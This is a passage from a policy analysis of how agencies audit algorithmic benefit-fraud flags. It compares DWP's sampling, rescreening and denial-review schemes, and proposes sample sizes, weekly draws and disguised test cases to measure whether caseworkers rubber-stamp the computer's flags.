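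The same weakness affects DWP's fairness analysis. Its model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals, and staff refused a similar share of the referrals in each group. DWP treated this mismatch as a reason to retrain the model. But if staff were more willing to refuse non-UK nationals on weak evidence, the model would look more accurate for that group than it was, and the mismatch would be larger than DWP's figures suggest.

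Scrutiny of such models is likely to grow. In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what share had been upheld. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave neither figure and stated that DWP doesn't use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to pick existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. That would bring DWP closer to the benefits agency's position.

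### A sample that ignores the model altogether

DWP also runs a much broader exercise that checks claims regardless of who or what approved them. Each year it samples five or six benefits and estimates how much of the money it paid out was wrong. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26. Overpayments came to 8.5% of Universal Credit spending, down from 9.7% the year before.

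This estimate includes errors that the model missed, errors that staff let through and changes that claimants never reported. It is the best of these figures for measuring how much public money is wrongly paid, but it can't show which safeguard failed. Most of the improvement in 2025–26 came from less fraud over earnings. The total doesn't show whether that reflects better checks or more honest claimants. The estimate also covers only benefits in payment, so it leaves out people whose claims DWP wrongly refused, which is the kind of error the American sample of denials is designed to find.

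Auditors can agree that an error occurred but disagree about who made it. DWP sometimes blames claimants for not properly declaring another benefit, even though its own records show that benefit. The National Audit Office thinks these cases should count as official errors. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to consider such income. A benefits agency would have the same disagreement over a wrong flag that a caseworker could have spotted only by opening a second database.

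The schemes differ most in whose decision the sample tests:

| Scheme | Decisions sampled | Source of the second verdict | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical rescreening | Slides a screener called negative | Another reader, same slide | The human reviewer |
| Denied unemployment claims | Refusals by a state agency | State investigator with new evidence | Staff, computers and incoming records together |
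| Elusion test | Documents left unread | The party's own reviewers | The algorithm or search terms |
| DWP's control sample | Advance requests, including low-risk ones | Benefit staff, who see no rating | The algorithm, if staff are right |
| DWP's fraud and error estimate | Benefits in payment | DWP's sampling exercise | The algorithm, staff and claimants together |

Only cervical rescreening isolates the human reviewer. It is also the scheme with the vaguest rule for drawing the sample.

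### What the benefits agency could copy

The agency could adopt the laboratories' timing and secrecy unchanged, since both fit the recheck procedure described earlier, but it should not copy their 10% rate. With 9,200 upheld flags, a simple lottery at that rate would give 920 rechecks and a useful 95% interval for sensitivity of about 52% to 65%. In a branch office with 300 upheld flags, the same rate would give only 30 rechecks, which could easily contain no missed errors. Small offices therefore have to recheck a larger share of their files or pool their results with other offices.

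The agency could adopt the unemployment programme's weekly draw, which spreads the experts' work over the year and reveals problems early. Drawing ten files a week would give 520 a year, but files in busier weeks would have a lower chance of being chosen. Each chosen file would represent 10 files in a week with 100 upheld flags and 25 in a week with 250. The agency would therefore have to record the number of upheld flags every week, including weeks when staff shortages prevented any draw.

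The minimum of 150 cases for each type of decision would need to rise, because it is enough to estimate a rough error rate among refusals but too small to estimate the reviewers' sensitivity well, which is what the agency wants to know. If a third of its flags concerned one type of claim, and reviewers performed on these as they do overall, rechecking 150 upheld flags would reveal seven or eight missed errors. The interval for sensitivity would run from about 41% to 73%.

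The investigators' new interviews are worth copying despite the cost, because they can uncover errors that the reviewer and the expert would otherwise both make. The agency could record two verdicts for each case, one on the file as the caseworker saw it and one after the extra enquiries. Experts should also check the whole claim, not just the reason it was flagged, and record procedural faults separately so they don't inflate the count of missed errors.

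The agency could copy DWP's blinding into the experts' instructions, but it would have to sample one stage later. DWP samples requests that the model passed and sends them to staff, while the agency needs to sample flags that staff upheld and send them to experts.

The agency could still use DWP's original arrangement as a cheap test of whether caseworkers defer to the computer. About 99% of unflagged claims are in order, so a caseworker who receives a few of them disguised as flags should clear nearly all. One who lets the flag stand on 40% of them is probably approving whatever the computer sends. The test is easier than spotting real wrong flags, because a wrongly flagged claim usually has some suspicious feature that triggered the flag, whereas a random claim may have none. Caseworkers who clear 91% of the disguised claims may still catch only 58% of real wrong flags. The agency would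 also have to keep a list of the disguised claims and block any debt notices on them until an expert had checked, or the test would create new wrong debts.
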